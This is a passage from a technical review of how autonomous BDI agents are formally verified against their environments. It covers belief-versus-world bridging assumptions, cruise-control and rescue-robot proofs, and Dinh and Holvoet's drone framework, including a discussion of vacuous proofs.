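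Two other studies of the same home-care task model the environment as an agent, written in the Brahms language. This agent chooses arbitrarily among the actions its programmer has given it. Events in the house therefore have a cause, and the programmer can put them in a sensible order. Dinh and Holvoet object that such a model can vary only through that agent's choices. If the programmer didn't include a visitor who unplugs the fridge, the checker won't test that case.

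An option between free percepts and a programmed household is to keep the percepts free but use logical assumptions to rule out some sequences. The satellite proofs do this with the assumption that planning succeeds. Dinh and Holvoet's own framework takes the same approach, but its assumptions are about measurements such as altitude instead of the agent's beliefs.

### Grids and graphs

Dinh and Holvoet give two examples of frameworks for special environments. The one by Aminof and colleagues is for agents on grids, and the one by Rubin is for agents that move along the edges of a graph. Dinh and Holvoet worry that we may not learn much about a robot in a real building from such low-fidelity models.

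Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives the example of a robot that has to clear rubbish from a grid, some of whose squares contain bins. The robot can move, sense its current square, pick up rubbish and drop it in a bin. The model represents the true amount of rubbish on each square, m(ℓ), separately from the robot's view of it, v(ℓ), which may be "unknown".

Winikoff's informal proof that the robot succeeds uses a measure of the work remaining:

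M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot is carrying. The sum runs over all squares, and w(ℓ) equals v(ℓ) if the robot has a belief about the square and N + 1 otherwise, where N is the most rubbish any square can hold. Sensing an unknown square lowers M because it replaces N + 1 with a number no greater than N. Picking up rubbish lowers M because carried rubbish counts half as much as rubbish on a square, and dropping it in a bin lowers M again because it then no longer counts. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the plans never produce two moves in a row. M therefore keeps falling until it reaches 0, when the robot is carrying nothing and believes every square is clean.

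The argument works for a grid of any size, but Winikoff deliberately left a gap in it. M is calculated from the robot's view, so the proof holds only if that view matches the real grid wherever it isn't "unknown". If the robot believes that a square containing rubbish is clean, it stops without visiting that square, believing it has finished. If it believes that a clean square contains rubbish, it tries forever to pick up rubbish that isn't there. Winikoff observed both failures when he ran an implementation. A faulty sensor, a failed grasp or a person dropping litter could cause the mismatch.

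Dividing the floor into squares caused neither failure. A far more detailed map would have led to the same result if the robot's view of it had been wrong. Dinh and Holvoet are right that a grid is a crude picture of a building, but this example suggests that the crude geometry may matter less than the assumption that the robot knows what is on each square.

### Automata and probabilities

A finite automaton models the environment as a fixed set of states, such as "lift working" and "lift broken", and can move between them whether or not the agent acts. Archibald and colleagues named modelling such changes as their next step, and later work on CAN adds an automaton to do it. Winikoff describes related research by Lomuscio and colleagues in which each agent is a finite-state machine and the verifier injects faults. The method distinguishes systems that can recover from a fault in at least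 one possible future from systems that recover in every future. When Winikoff was writing, the researchers had tried this on a protocol for sending a single bit.

Probabilistic models also say how likely each change is. In a Markov decision process, every action in every state has a list of possible next states with a probability for each. Dinh and Holvoet cite two multi-agent studies with environments of this kind. Archibald and colleagues mention a simplified form of AgentSpeak, known as LISA, whose agents PRISM can check for probabilistic and time-limited properties. (They also use PRISM for their own CAN models, where every transition gets the same probability. That is just a way of getting the file into PRISM and tells us nothing about the environment.)

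Dinh and Holvoet accept that Markov decision processes can capture more complicated behaviour, but their claim that these models cannot express an environment's temporal properties seems too strong. A modeller can express many rules about time by adding memory to the states, for instance by splitting "lift broken" into "broken for one step" and "broken for two steps", though this requires more states. Writing the rule as a logical formula is usually easier, which is a fair argument for their approach.

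### How well does the claim hold up?

The table sets the treatments side by side, with one work for each.

| Environment | Work | Tool | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: actions change beliefs directly | Xu and colleagues, patrol robot | CAN-verify | Every move succeeds, and the robot always knows it |
| One environment written by hand | Bordini and colleagues, auctions | CASP with Spin or Java Pathfinder | Formulas can mention the real winner, but only of this auction |
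| Unconstrained percepts | Dennis and colleagues, satellite without added assumptions | AJPF | Safety results are robust, but the agent may wait forever for a route |
| Constrained percepts | Dinh and Holvoet, inspection drone | nuXmv | The guarantee lapses if a stated assumption is false |
| Grid or graph | Winikoff, waste robot | Proof by hand | The result covers every grid size, provided the robot's view is correct |
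| Finite automaton | Later work on CAN | BigraphER | The world can change by itself, but only in the listed ways |
| Probabilistic model | LISA | PRISM | The answer can be a probability, which is only as good as the probabilities put in |

Dinh and Holvoet's phrase "without considering the environment" is a fair description of the first row and of Jensen's GOAL proof. The clearest examples appeared after they made their claim, although Jensen builds on a GOAL framework from 2007. The phrase describes the other methods poorly. Bordini and colleagues needed a written environment before they could start a check, and the satellite and home-care studies use a deliberately weak environment model.

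Dinh and Holvoet also give no count to support the word "most". Their related-work section discusses ten papers, and all ten represent the environment somehow: two use grids or graphs, three use probabilities, four use the free variables or Brahms agent of the home-care robot, and one, by Dennis and colleagues, uses logical assumptions about percepts. Special environments are common in this list, but ten papers are too few to show what most researchers do.

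Elsewhere in the same paper they make a more careful observation, which fits the evidence better. Verifiers often describe the environment with the same discrete variables that the agent receives as input, and either express the effects of actions in those variables or ignore them. In the home-care model with free variables, "the fridge door is open" is a sensor reading, and the model has no separate variable for the door's actual state that could contradict it. Winikoff could show his robot failing because his model recorded both the true state of the rubbish and the robot's own record of it. Without that separate true state, no percept can be false, however freely the verifier lets the percepts vary.

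## What does a proof about beliefs establish about the world?

Dennis and colleagues aim to prove □B¬bad, a property of the agent's beliefs, instead of □¬bad, a claim about the world. A verifier needs a bridging assumption, a stated premise that links beliefs to facts, to derive □¬bad from □B¬bad.

Let "bad" mean that a satellite's thruster is broken. Then □B¬bad means that the agent always believes the thruster works, and □¬bad means that the thruster always does work. Neither formula implies the other. The discretisation layer reports a broken thruster when the pressure in its outgoing fuel line drops below 1. If the line ruptures while the pressure sensor is stuck at 65.3, the layer sends no report, and an agent that assumes the thruster works unless told otherwise keeps believing that it does, so □B¬bad holds and □¬bad fails. If the sensor instead sticks at 0 on a healthy thruster, the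 agent believes the thruster is broken and switches fuel lines unnecessarily, so □¬bad holds and □B¬bad fails.

The missing premise for a safety claim is

□(B¬bad ⇒ ¬bad)

Suppose the agent is right whenever it believes that nothing bad is happening. Then a proof that it always believes this (□B¬bad) establishes that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). The premise still allows needless alarms, which can't undermine the safety claim but can stop a robot from getting anything done. Similarly, if the agent is right whenever it believes that something good is happening (□(B good ⇒ good)), then a proof that it eventually believes this (◇B good) establishes that something good eventually happens (◇good).

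The variant that AJPF can check directly, □¬B bad (the agent never believes that something bad is happening), needs a different premise, □(bad ⇒ B bad), which means that the agent notices every bad event. This premise is harder to satisfy. An agent whose pressure sensor is unplugged may have no belief about the thruster either way. It then never falsely believes that the thruster works, but it also doesn't notice when the thruster breaks.

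Evidence for a bridging assumption, which links an agent's beliefs to the world, has to come from outside the agent. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives KD45 as the logic of belief for BDI agents. In KD45 the formula B(B f ⇒ f) is a theorem, so an agent that reasons by this logic believes that whatever it believes is true, however bad its sensors are.

### Finding a survivor on a grid

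The search-and-rescue robot is an example of how a verifier can combine a proof about beliefs with bridging assumptions. The robot looks for one buried human on a 3 × 3 grid, and its sensor detects a human only in the robot's own square. Its program picks an unchecked square, records the belief that the robot is there, and then orders the move. When the robot leaves a square without having seen anyone, the program marks that square as empty.

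The model checking result from earlier, that a robot that never believes it sees the human eventually believes it has visited every square, has this form:

□¬B human ⇒ ◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)

The check took 14 seconds and 13 states. (When Dennis and colleagues write the formula out for all nine squares, they put the whole implication inside the □. Read literally, that version would require a robot that has found nobody to keep revisiting every square forever. The argument below needs the version given here.)

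This formula is about beliefs only. To show that the robot really finds the human, the team added three premises:

- **Correct sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** at every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is in that square.
- **Stationary human:** there is a square (a,b) on the grid where the human always is.

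The conclusion follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the robot believes at some moment that it sees a human. Since its sensors are correct, the two are in the same square, and the robot has found the human.
2. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the model checking result, it eventually believes it is in each of the nine squares, including (a,b).
3. Since its movement is correct, it really is in (a,b) at that moment, and so is the human, who never moves.
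4. Since its sensors are correct, it then believes it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition in step 2. Only the case in step 1 is possible.

Dennis and colleagues also had an online theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, derive the result automatically for the 3 × 3 grid.

Each premise is necessary. If the sensors miss a survivor buried too deep in the rubble, the robot visits all nine squares, marks each as empty, concludes that the whole area is empty, and leaves. Every internal property still holds, including the earlier one about when the robot believes it can leave. If the sensors instead raise a false alarm because of a warm pipe in (0,1), the robot believes it has found the human and sends the lifting robot to (0,1), while the survivor waits in (2,2).

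If the robot doesn't move correctly, for example because its wheels spin on loose rubble as it tries to leave (0,0) for (0,1), it still believes it is in (0,1), scans (0,0) a second time, and marks (0,1) as empty. The model checking result doesn't rule this out, because the robot's beliefs about its position come from its own plans and not from a sensor. If a programmer deleted every `move_to` command from the printed program, the robot would never move, but if it never saw a human, it would still eventually believe it had visited all nine squares.

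If the human can move, the search can fail even with perfect sensors and motors. If the human crawls from (2,2) to (0,0) after the robot has checked (0,0) but before it reaches (2,2), the two are never in the same square. Dennis and colleagues point out that the derivation required them to state openly the premise that the human does not move.

The premise about movement has a further problem. The searching robot records its new position *before* it orders the move, so for a short time it believes it is in a square that it hasn't reached. Taken literally, correct movement is therefore false for this program even if the motors are perfect. Dennis and colleagues accept that handling location in this way would be dangerous in practice, and explain that they did it to keep the example simple. The argument survives with a weaker premise:

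□(B at(X,Y) ⇒ ◇ the robot is at (X,Y))

The robot eventually reaches every square that it believes it is in. Since the human is still in (a,b) when the robot gets there, step 4 works as before. The argument does not use the other half of correct movement, that the robot always knows which square it is in.

Dennis and colleagues note that assuming "correct sensors" also means assuming that the interpreter of the agent's language turns percepts into beliefs correctly and at suitable times. They suggest using AJPF's percept operator, P, to separate the two assumptions. A model checker can test whether the agent and interpreter respond properly when the percept `human` is present. Other evidence then has to support only the smaller assumption that the percept is present exactly when the robot and the human share a square.

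### Which real runs does a proof cover?

An internal property can be proved to hold on a real robot without assuming that the robot's beliefs are true. Let E be the set of percept sequences the checker explores, and R the set of sequences the agent could receive in reality. For a given program and interpreter, the agent's beliefs, goals and actions depend only on the percepts it receives. If R ⊆ E, the checker's environment over-approximates the real one, so an internal property that holds for every sequence in E also holds on the real robot.

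This is a strong result because it covers faulty sensors as well as working ones. The searching robot has one percept, which is either present or absent each time the robot checks. A perfect detector, one that never fires and one that fires at random each produce a sequence of these values, and the checker has tried every such sequence. Modelling one detector in detail would give a result for that detector only. The argument doesn't extend to external properties, because E contains no facts for the percepts to match.

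The conclusion depends on R really being a subset of E, which can fail in three ways.

The list of percepts may be incomplete. Suppose a car's speed controller has a plan that accelerates whenever the percept `merge_now` arrives, but the person who compiled the list overlooked this percept. The checker never triggers the plan, so it can prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe. On a real road, the agent can violate this property the first time `merge_now` arrives. Compiling the list from the discretisation layer's code, as the team did, makes an omission less likely, but the list can become incomplete if that code later changes.

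A verifier may also leave out known percepts to limit state explosion. One satellite proof allowed only thruster x to fail, so a run in which thruster y fails is in R but not in E. Some reductions are harmless. With the placeholder `plan`, for example, a real run differs from an explored run only in the name of a route. The same reasoning does not apply to thruster y, because the agent stores beliefs about each thruster and acts on them.

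The third failure comes from timing, because percepts in the model change only when the agent acts. Suppose a plan has the agent check that it believes `safe`, record that it is speeding up, and then accelerate. On the road, the percept `safe` may disappear between the recording and the acceleration. The agent reads its percepts once per cycle, so it drops the belief, but it may still accelerate because the plan doesn't repeat the check. In the model, recording a belief is not an action, so the percepts stay fixed and the checker finds no violation.

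Some of the team's own plans for changing lanes have a similar gap. After checking `safe_left`, the agent prevents its other intentions from interrupting and removes a shared fact about its last lane change, and only then orders the manoeuvre. (The removal may itself count as an action in the checker, in which case the checker does explore a change of percepts at that point.)

### A car that believes it is safe

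A percept may be wrong even if the inclusion argument holds completely. The team's third example, a cruise-control agent, shows how much can depend on one percept.

The KeYmaera proof on which the example builds comes from *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011). They modelled a car following another along a lane and proved that the two never collide. The following car may brake at any time, and it may stay still once it has stopped. It may choose freely between braking, coasting and accelerating only when this condition holds:

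x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x and v are position and speed, with f for the follower and l for the leader. A is the maximum acceleration, b is the braking every car can reliably achieve, B is the hardest any car can brake, and ε is the longest reaction time. If the condition fails, a moving follower has to brake.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as possible just as the follower starts to accelerate:

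- The follower accelerates for half a second. It covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s.
- It then brakes at 5 m/s² and needs another 31²/10 = 96.1 m to stop, so it covers 111.35 m in all.
- The leader stops in 30²/16 = 56.25 m.

The follower therefore needs a gap of 111.35 − 56.25 = 55.1 m, and the condition gives the same figure.

Dennis and colleagues reproduce this condition in their 2013 preprint and in the journal version, but without the term εv_f, the distance that the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. This looks like a copying error, since they attribute the formula to Loos and colleagues, who include the term. In the example, the shorter formula requires a gap of only 34.1 m. With a gap of 40 m, it would therefore permit acceleration, and in the worst case the follower would still be travelling at about 12 m/s (44 km/h) when it hit the stopped leader.

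The agent proof succeeds with either formula. The agent tries to drive at the speed limit, and one of its rules allows it to accelerate if it believes `safe` and the driver is using neither pedal. It can receive four percepts: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. In just under seven minutes and 7,127 states, AJPF proved

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

At every moment, if accelerating is the agent's latest action, the agent believes `safe`. In the team's ordinary tests, a Java environment calculated the safe distance and sent the percept. During model checking, the checker supplied or withheld `safe` freely and never evaluated a distance formula. The proof would succeed even if the car decided whether to send `safe` by tossing a coin. (Dennis and colleagues don't print the Java code for the tests, so the error may never have reached the software.)

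The paper states the assumption that `safe` is calculated correctly. It aims to show that the agent's additional behaviour, such as trying to reach the speed limit and obeying the driver, does not interfere with the safety rules that Loos and colleagues had already verified. The formula supports this for one of those rules but omits the rule that the follower must brake when the distance condition fails, so an agent that coasted towards the car in front would also satisfy the formula.

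The agent does have a plan for braking, but the trigger is the *loss* of the belief `safe`. Suppose the driver switches the system on at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m. The collision proof allows this starting point, since any gap above 33.75 m is enough if both cars brake at once, but it requires the follower to start braking. The agent has never believed `safe`, so it cannot lose that belief and trigger the braking plan. As printed, its plans would make it wait without braking until it could accelerate, and the verified property would hold throughout.

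A claim that the real car never hits the one in front needs all of the following:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent accelerates only when it believes `safe` | Proved by Dennis and colleagues with AJPF |
| The agent brakes in time whenever it lacks that belief | A plan covers some cases, and the verified property covers none |
| The agent believes `safe` only when the distance condition holds | Assumed by Dennis and colleagues |
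| Cars that obey the condition and the braking rule never collide | Proved by Loos and colleagues with KeYmaera |
| Positions and speeds are accurate and no more than ε out of date | Assumed by Loos and colleagues, who leave inaccurate sensors to future work |
| The brakes achieve at least b, and the leader brakes no harder than B | Assumed by Loos and colleagues |

The belief `safe` may also have to match a legal standard. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance, but Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that it doesn't clearly define that distance. Someone has to choose a precise definition before a verifier can check whether the percept is correct.

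### Judging the agent like a pilot

Dennis and colleagues would accept most of this, since they claim guarantees only about an agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions. They write in the preprint that "the most crucial aspect" of verification is showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In the journal version, they call this one of the most crucial aspects.

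Fisher and colleagues defend this position at greater length. They argue on practical grounds that no model of the world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. They also compare the agent with a person, whom we regard as behaving safely if they use the information they have and competently make the safest choice they can see. By that standard, a robot that misses a survivor under rubble has not malfunctioned, because it made the best decision it could. Fisher and colleagues want to distinguish such accidents from cases in which a robot has registered a danger and goes ahead anyway, and they expect this difference to matter to the public.

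They apply the comparison to certification, where an applicant has to convince a regulator that a system is safe. The safety case for a conventional aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and doesn't examine the pilot's choices further. A model checker can examine an agent's choices in detail, which is an improvement because it replaces an assumption about the decision-maker with evidence.

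Fisher and colleagues also show what it means to verify that an agent "tries". Proving that a satellite always believes it is on its path would require the satellite never to drift off, so they divide the problem in two. Evidence about the sensors has to show that the satellite eventually recognises that it has left the path. The model checker then shows that once the agent believes this, it forms an intention to return. The lifting robot needs similar treatment if it keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the human is clear. That report may never arrive, so Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the robot ever comes to believe the human is free. They proved instead that after the robot learns where the human is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

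The comparison with a pilot is weaker when it comes to information. A pilot whose altimeter has frozen can look out of the window or check other instruments. The cruise-control agent either receives `safe` or doesn't, while the distances and speeds stay in the software beneath it. All the information it has amounts to four yes-or-no facts. Judging distances and doubting instruments are part of a pilot's competence, but the verified program doesn't include them.

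The comparison is also more useful for assigning blame than for estimating risk. If the car crashes because of the missing term, investigators know from the proof that the agent did not accelerate without believing `safe`, so they can examine the formula, the sensors and the brakes instead. A passenger cannot use the proof to estimate how likely the crash was. Fisher and colleagues recognise this limit, and divide the analysis of an autonomous system into whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Their article deals only with the choices.

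Their general claim is also broader than the properties that AJPF checks. They express it roughly as

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

One formal requirement might be that an agent does not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad. An agent with no beliefs about consequences satisfies this automatically, however reckless it is. AJPF's property language also cannot express the requirement. The cruise-control agent stores no prediction that accelerating might cause a crash. Its proof concerns the belief `safe`, and is useful because a programmer made acceleration depend on that belief.

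Some of the published properties don't even mention a decision. Fisher and colleagues describe an agent for unmanned aircraft and a small set of rules taken from the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is a danger of collision. The verified version is

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

Both sides of this formula are beliefs, so an agent that always believed it was heading right would satisfy it without ever turning. The cruise-control property uses the action operator A, so it constrains what the agent orders the car to do. The pilot's rule could also constrain the agent's orders if the formula required it to order a right turn whenever it believed another aircraft was approaching, although the agent's own aircraft would still need working controls to carry out the turn.

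## How can assumptions about the environment be written into the proof?

In the cruise-control proof, safety depended on a percept, `safe`, that software outside the proof had to compute correctly. Dinh and Holvoet include this kind of software, the discretisation layer, in their proof. Like Dennis and colleagues, they state assumptions about the environment in temporal logic, but their assumptions are about measurements instead of percepts and beliefs.

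### A table, a layer and a list of assumptions

The framework represents the decision program as a policy (S, A, π), which amounts to a lookup table. S is a list of state variables, which serve as percepts, and each has a finite set of values. A is a set of actions. The function π assigns a set of actions, possibly empty, to every combination of the variables' values.

Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, an experience report from November 2020, give a small example for a drone. It has three variables with two values each: the drone is flying or landed, it has or hasn't reached its destination, and its battery is above or below a threshold. That makes eight rows, and the drone lands in three of them. An algorithm for simplifying logical formulas reduces the three rows to one condition:

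land = (flying ∧ reached) ∨ (flying ∧ battery below)

The condition selects exactly the same rows as the table. For a table with hundreds of thousands of rows, this reduction makes the model small enough to check.

A policy is simpler than a BDI program because it has no plans or intentions. It always responds to the same state-variable values with the same actions, so anything the drone has to remember must be in a state variable. Dinh and Holvoet write that their framework could be extended to agent programming languages, and cite the automatic translation of the home-care robot's rules as a precedent. A translation of a BDI program would also have to reproduce how its interpreter selects plans and advances intentions.

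The discretisation layer consists of one finite-state machine for each state variable. Each machine has a set of inputs I, a set of values S for its variable, an initial value, and a function δ: I × S → S that calculates the new value from the latest input and the old value. An input can be a number, a label such as "stable" or "lost", or an event such as a command from the operator. Because δ uses the old value, earlier inputs can affect the current one. For instance, the variable for manual control switches to "on" when the operator asks for control and stays on until the operator gives it back.

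The environment has no program of its own. Without assumptions, every measurement can take any value at every step, so the drone's altitude could go from 0 to 80 metres and back to 3. Assumptions then rule out some of these sequences. They can mention the inputs to the discretisation layer and the actions the drone is executing, and the model checker nuXmv tests whether every run satisfies

φ_assumptions ⇒ φ_property

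The satellite proofs had the same form. The difference is in the vocabulary available on both sides of the arrow.

### A wrong threshold inside the proof

Suppose the two battery thresholds, which separate "critical" from "low" and "low" from "ok", should be 20% and 40%. A safety rule requires a drone with less than 20% charge to be flying home, landing or already on the ground. Let `retreat` stand for those three options. A programmer types 2 instead of 20. A verifier whose boundary lies after the discretisation layer can only write the rule in terms of the percept:

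□(S_battery = critical ⇒ retreat)

The policy satisfies this, so the proof succeeds, and the real drone carries on inspecting with 15% charge. A verifier whose boundary lies before the layer can write

□(battery < 20 ⇒ retreat)

and the checker returns a run in which the charge is 15, the layer reports "low", and the drone sets off for the next inspection point.

The wider boundary also lets a verifier ask whether 20% is enough. If the verifier assumes that the charge falls by up to one percentage point per step and that the flight home takes up to 25 steps, the checker can find a run in which the drone turns back at 19% and runs out of power on the way. This question can't be stated with percepts alone, because "critical" isn't tied to any flight time or distance.

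This helps only if two conditions are met. First, the property must have its own number, taken from the requirements. If the verifier writes the property in terms of "critical", or copies the mistyped threshold into it, the check will still miss the error. None of the three properties that Dinh and Holvoet print mentions the battery, so those formulas don't directly test the battery thresholds, although the thresholds are inside their boundary. Second, the model of the layer must match the software on the drone. The checker works on a description of the layer in nuXmv's own language, so it would miss a threshold that is right in the description but wrong in the flight code. Program model checking was meant to avoid this weakness of ordinary model checking.

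*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) verifies the rover's agent with AJPF and uses Dafny, a program verifier based on automated theorem proving, to show that the agent interprets information from the environment correctly.

### The pylon-inspection drone

Dinh and Holvoet tried the framework on a drone that flies to a series of points around a pylon. The decision software came from the SafeDroneWare research project and runs on a real DJI Matrice 100. Its policy has 17 actions and 16 state variables. Thirteen of the variables have two possible values and three have three, which gives 221,184 combinations.

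The perception software supplies eleven kinds of input. Four are numerical: the distances to the inspection points, the distance to the landing location, the altitude and the battery level. Five are events from the operator's side, such as permission to start or an order to abort. The other two give the status of the communication link and of the obstacle detector.

The framework paper prints three properties:

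1. □(altitude = 0 ⇒ distance_to_landing_location = 0). Whenever the drone is on the ground, it is at the landing location.
2. □(altitude > 0 ⇒ O mission_start). The drone is in the air only if the operator has given permission to start. The operator O means "at some moment up to now".
3. ◇(point_index = 3). The drone eventually visits all three inspection points. The layer raises the index by one each time the distance to the current point is 0.

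None of these holds if the measurements can change freely. The table lists most of the printed assumptions. In the formulas, next(x) is the value of x at the next step.

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| □(take_off ⇒ next(altitude) > altitude) | Taking off always gains height | A motor that fails to start |
| □((next(altitude) = 0 ∧ altitude > 0) ⇒ land) | The drone reaches the ground only by executing `land` | A crash |
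| Distances change only in the air, and only during `go_to_point`, `go_to_landing_location` or `manual_control` | Nothing else moves the drone | Wind that pushes it sideways as it lands |
| altitude = 0 ∧ distance_to_landing_location = 0, at the first step | The drone starts on the ground at the landing location | A start from a car park |
| ◇configure_mission and ◇mission_start | The operator eventually configures the mission and permits the start | An operator who goes home |
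| □¬mission_abort | The operator never aborts | A change of plan |

The first property shows how the policy and the assumptions work together. The drone starts at the landing location and can't move sideways while it is on the ground. Once in the air, it can return to the ground only by executing `land`. The policy therefore has to order `land` only at the landing location, and the checker tests this part against the decision table. The drone touches down where it began its descent, since `land` does not move it sideways.

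The table also shows how much the theorem leaves out. Dinh and Holvoet describe the first property as requiring the drone to always land at the predefined location, but the second assumption excludes cases where the drone breaks a rotor and falls into a field. Read literally, that assumption also excludes cases where an operator takes manual control and lands the drone on a road, unless the policy executes `land` at the same time. An engineer who disagrees with either exclusion can point to the formula that causes it.

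The printed list omits some obvious facts. It doesn't relate the distances to one another, so the model may allow the drone to be at an inspection point and at the landing location at the same time, even if they are 50 metres apart. As in the satellite's environment, such extra freedom can't hide a real violation of these three properties.

### From counterexample to assumption

Dinh and Holvoet derived the assumptions partly from their knowledge of the application and partly from counterexamples. According to the experience report, the verifier first checks a property with no assumptions. If the checker returns a counterexample that rests on a missing assumption, the verifier adds the assumption and checks again, repeating this until the property holds.

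For the landing property, the first counterexample might have the drone in the wrong place at the first step, so the verifier adds the assumption about where it starts. In the next, the drone might move to a different place while still on the ground. After the verifier rules that out, the checker might find a drone that is flying at one step and on the ground at the next, without having landed. Each of these absurd runs reveals a fact about drones that nobody had thought to write down.

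Dinh and Holvoet report that some other counterexamples showed them possible failures they had not considered when designing the drone. They don't describe these cases or say whether any led them to change the policy.

That choice needs care because a counterexample can result from a missing assumption or a wrong policy, and the checker does not distinguish between them. One requirement in the experience report is that the drone always notifies its operator when its battery is low, it is blocked, communication is degraded or obstacle detection fails. The drone can't send anything over a lost link, so the researchers assume that the link is never lost, which is reasonable for a notification. But a team in a hurry could remove any counterexample by adding an assumption, including one caused by a wrong policy, and the check would still pass.

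The procedure also stops at the first sufficient set of assumptions, which may not be the weakest. A passing check doesn't show that each assumption was needed, although Dinh and Holvoet write that the procedure gave them "all necessary assumptions". A verifier can test this by removing one assumption at a time and rerunning the check. If the property still holds, the theorem is stronger without that assumption.

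Repeating checks this often is practical only if they are fast. In the experience report, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the policy, with a limit of 20 minutes per property. NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, proved each of the four properties in under 0.6 seconds. Alloy took one to four seconds, but searched only for counterexamples of up to 50 steps. ProB and TLC reached no result on the full policy, even when assumptions were missing and the property was false. Spin took 2 minutes 43 seconds to find a counterexample to the landing property without assumptions, and could not prove any property with the assumptions in place.

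The researchers attribute the difference in timings to ProB, Spin and TLC storing states one by one, while NuSMV represents large sets of states with a compact diagram. The comparison covers one drone and the researchers' own models, and they warn against generalising from it. It also used a narrower boundary than the framework paper. The checkers received the discrete state variables directly, on the assumption that these "are always monitored correctly", so the battery thresholds do not affect the timings.

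### Real numbers and whole numbers

Including measurements in the model requires choosing what kind of numbers to use for them. Dinh and Holvoet built one version in which distances, altitude and battery level are real numbers, as they are for the drone, and another in which they are whole numbers within fixed limits. nuXmv verified all the properties in both versions within a few seconds, but the two results have different strengths.

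A model with real-valued measurements has infinitely many states. For such systems, Dinh and Holvoet use methods based on bounded model checking, which searches for a counterexample up to a chosen length. If the shortest counterexample has 60 steps and the search stops at 50, the checker misses it. If the measurements are bounded whole numbers instead, the model has finitely many states and the checker can cover every run, but the model describes the drone less precisely. For example, if altitude is recorded in whole metres, a drone hovering 40 centimetres above a road may count as having landed.

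Even a longer search may not find a counterexample to a false property with "eventually". A counterexample to ◇(point_index = 3) is an infinite run in which the drone never finishes, and a bounded search normally represents it as a finite series of steps followed by a loop back to an earlier one. Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago (2022) point out in *LTL falsification in infinite-state systems* that a false property of an infinite-state system may have no counterexample of this shape, although one always exists in a finite-state system.

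Suppose, for example, that the inspection drone halves its distance to the inspection point at every step, from 8 metres to 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The distance never reaches 0, so the layer never counts the point as visited. No distance occurs twice, so the run contains no loop, and a search for loops of any length will not find it. Cimatti and colleagues developed a method for such cases. It describes the run indirectly through a chain of regions and proves that the system must move from each region to the next.

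With whole numbers the problem disappears, because a whole number that shrinks must shrink by at least 1. A drone 8 metres away arrives after at most 8 steps. The integer model therefore contains an unwritten assumption about minimum progress, which comes from the choice of number type. A verifier could state such an assumption explicitly, for example that each step brings the drone at least 10 centimetres closer or all the way to the point. Upper limits also add unwritten assumptions. If the highest altitude in the model is 100, then assuming that `take_off` always gains height excludes any run in which the drone executes `take_off` at 100.

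### Proofs that succeed because nothing satisfies the assumptions

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If no run can satisfy all the assumptions together, then φ_assumptions ⇒ φ_property is true in every run for any property, and the proof is vacuous. This is a risk when a procedure keeps adding assumptions until the check passes, because a contradiction among them also makes it pass.

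One of Dinh and Holvoet's printed assumptions shows how this could happen. They describe it in words as the assumption that "eventually, the UAV is never blocked", and it belongs to the property that the drone visits all three points. With d for the distance to the current inspection point, the formula is

◇□(go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3 ∧ next(d) < d)

Read literally, the assumption requires three things to hold at every step from some moment on: the drone is executing `go_to_point`, the index is below 3, and the distance is shrinking. The second requirement conflicts with the property. In the printed machine the index only goes up, so if it ever reached 3 it would stay there and the assumption would be false. The drone therefore never completes its inspection in any run that satisfies the assumption. This means the implication can be true in every run only if no run satisfies the assumptions.

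With bounded whole numbers, no run can satisfy the assumptions. The index can rise only a few times, so the drone eventually has one fixed target, and the distance to it would have to shrink forever, which is impossible for a bounded whole number. The complete check would therefore succeed vacuously.

With real numbers, the drone that keeps halving its distance satisfies the formula and never finishes, so the implication is false unless one of the unprinted assumptions excludes it. A search for loops misses this kind of counterexample. Under the literal reading, both versions could therefore pass, as Dinh and Holvoet report they did, without providing evidence that the drone completes a mission.

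The researchers probably meant something else. Replacing one "and" with an arrow gives

◇□((go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3) ⇒ next(d) < d)

From some moment on, whenever the drone is heading for a point it has not yet inspected, it gets closer. This matches the description in words and allows the drone to finish, because it requires nothing more once the index is 3. The experience report states comparable assumptions as conditions, for example that if the drone keeps executing `take_off`, it will eventually be flying. The mistake may be only in the printed formula. The specification that Dinh and Holvoet put online would show which version nuXmv checked. It would also show whether the index can return to 0 for a new mission. If it can, the printed formula would no longer rule out the property.

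A consistency check exposes this kind of conflict without any need to guess what the authors of a formula intended. The verifier asks the model checker to prove

¬φ_assumptions

that is, that the assumptions never all hold together. If the proof succeeds, every theorem that relies on them is vacuous, and removing assumptions one by one will show which of them conflict. If it fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies every assumption, and an engineer can read through it to see whether it resembles a flight. For the integer version of the drone, the literal formula would fail this test immediately. For the real-valued version, a bounded search would find no run that satisfies the assumptions, which is a reason for suspicion but proves nothing.

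Consistent assumptions can still make a property trivially true. The second property restricts the drone only when it is in the air, so it would hold under assumptions that kept the drone on the ground forever. A verifier can test for this by looking for a run in which all the assumptions hold and the altitude is above 0 at some point.

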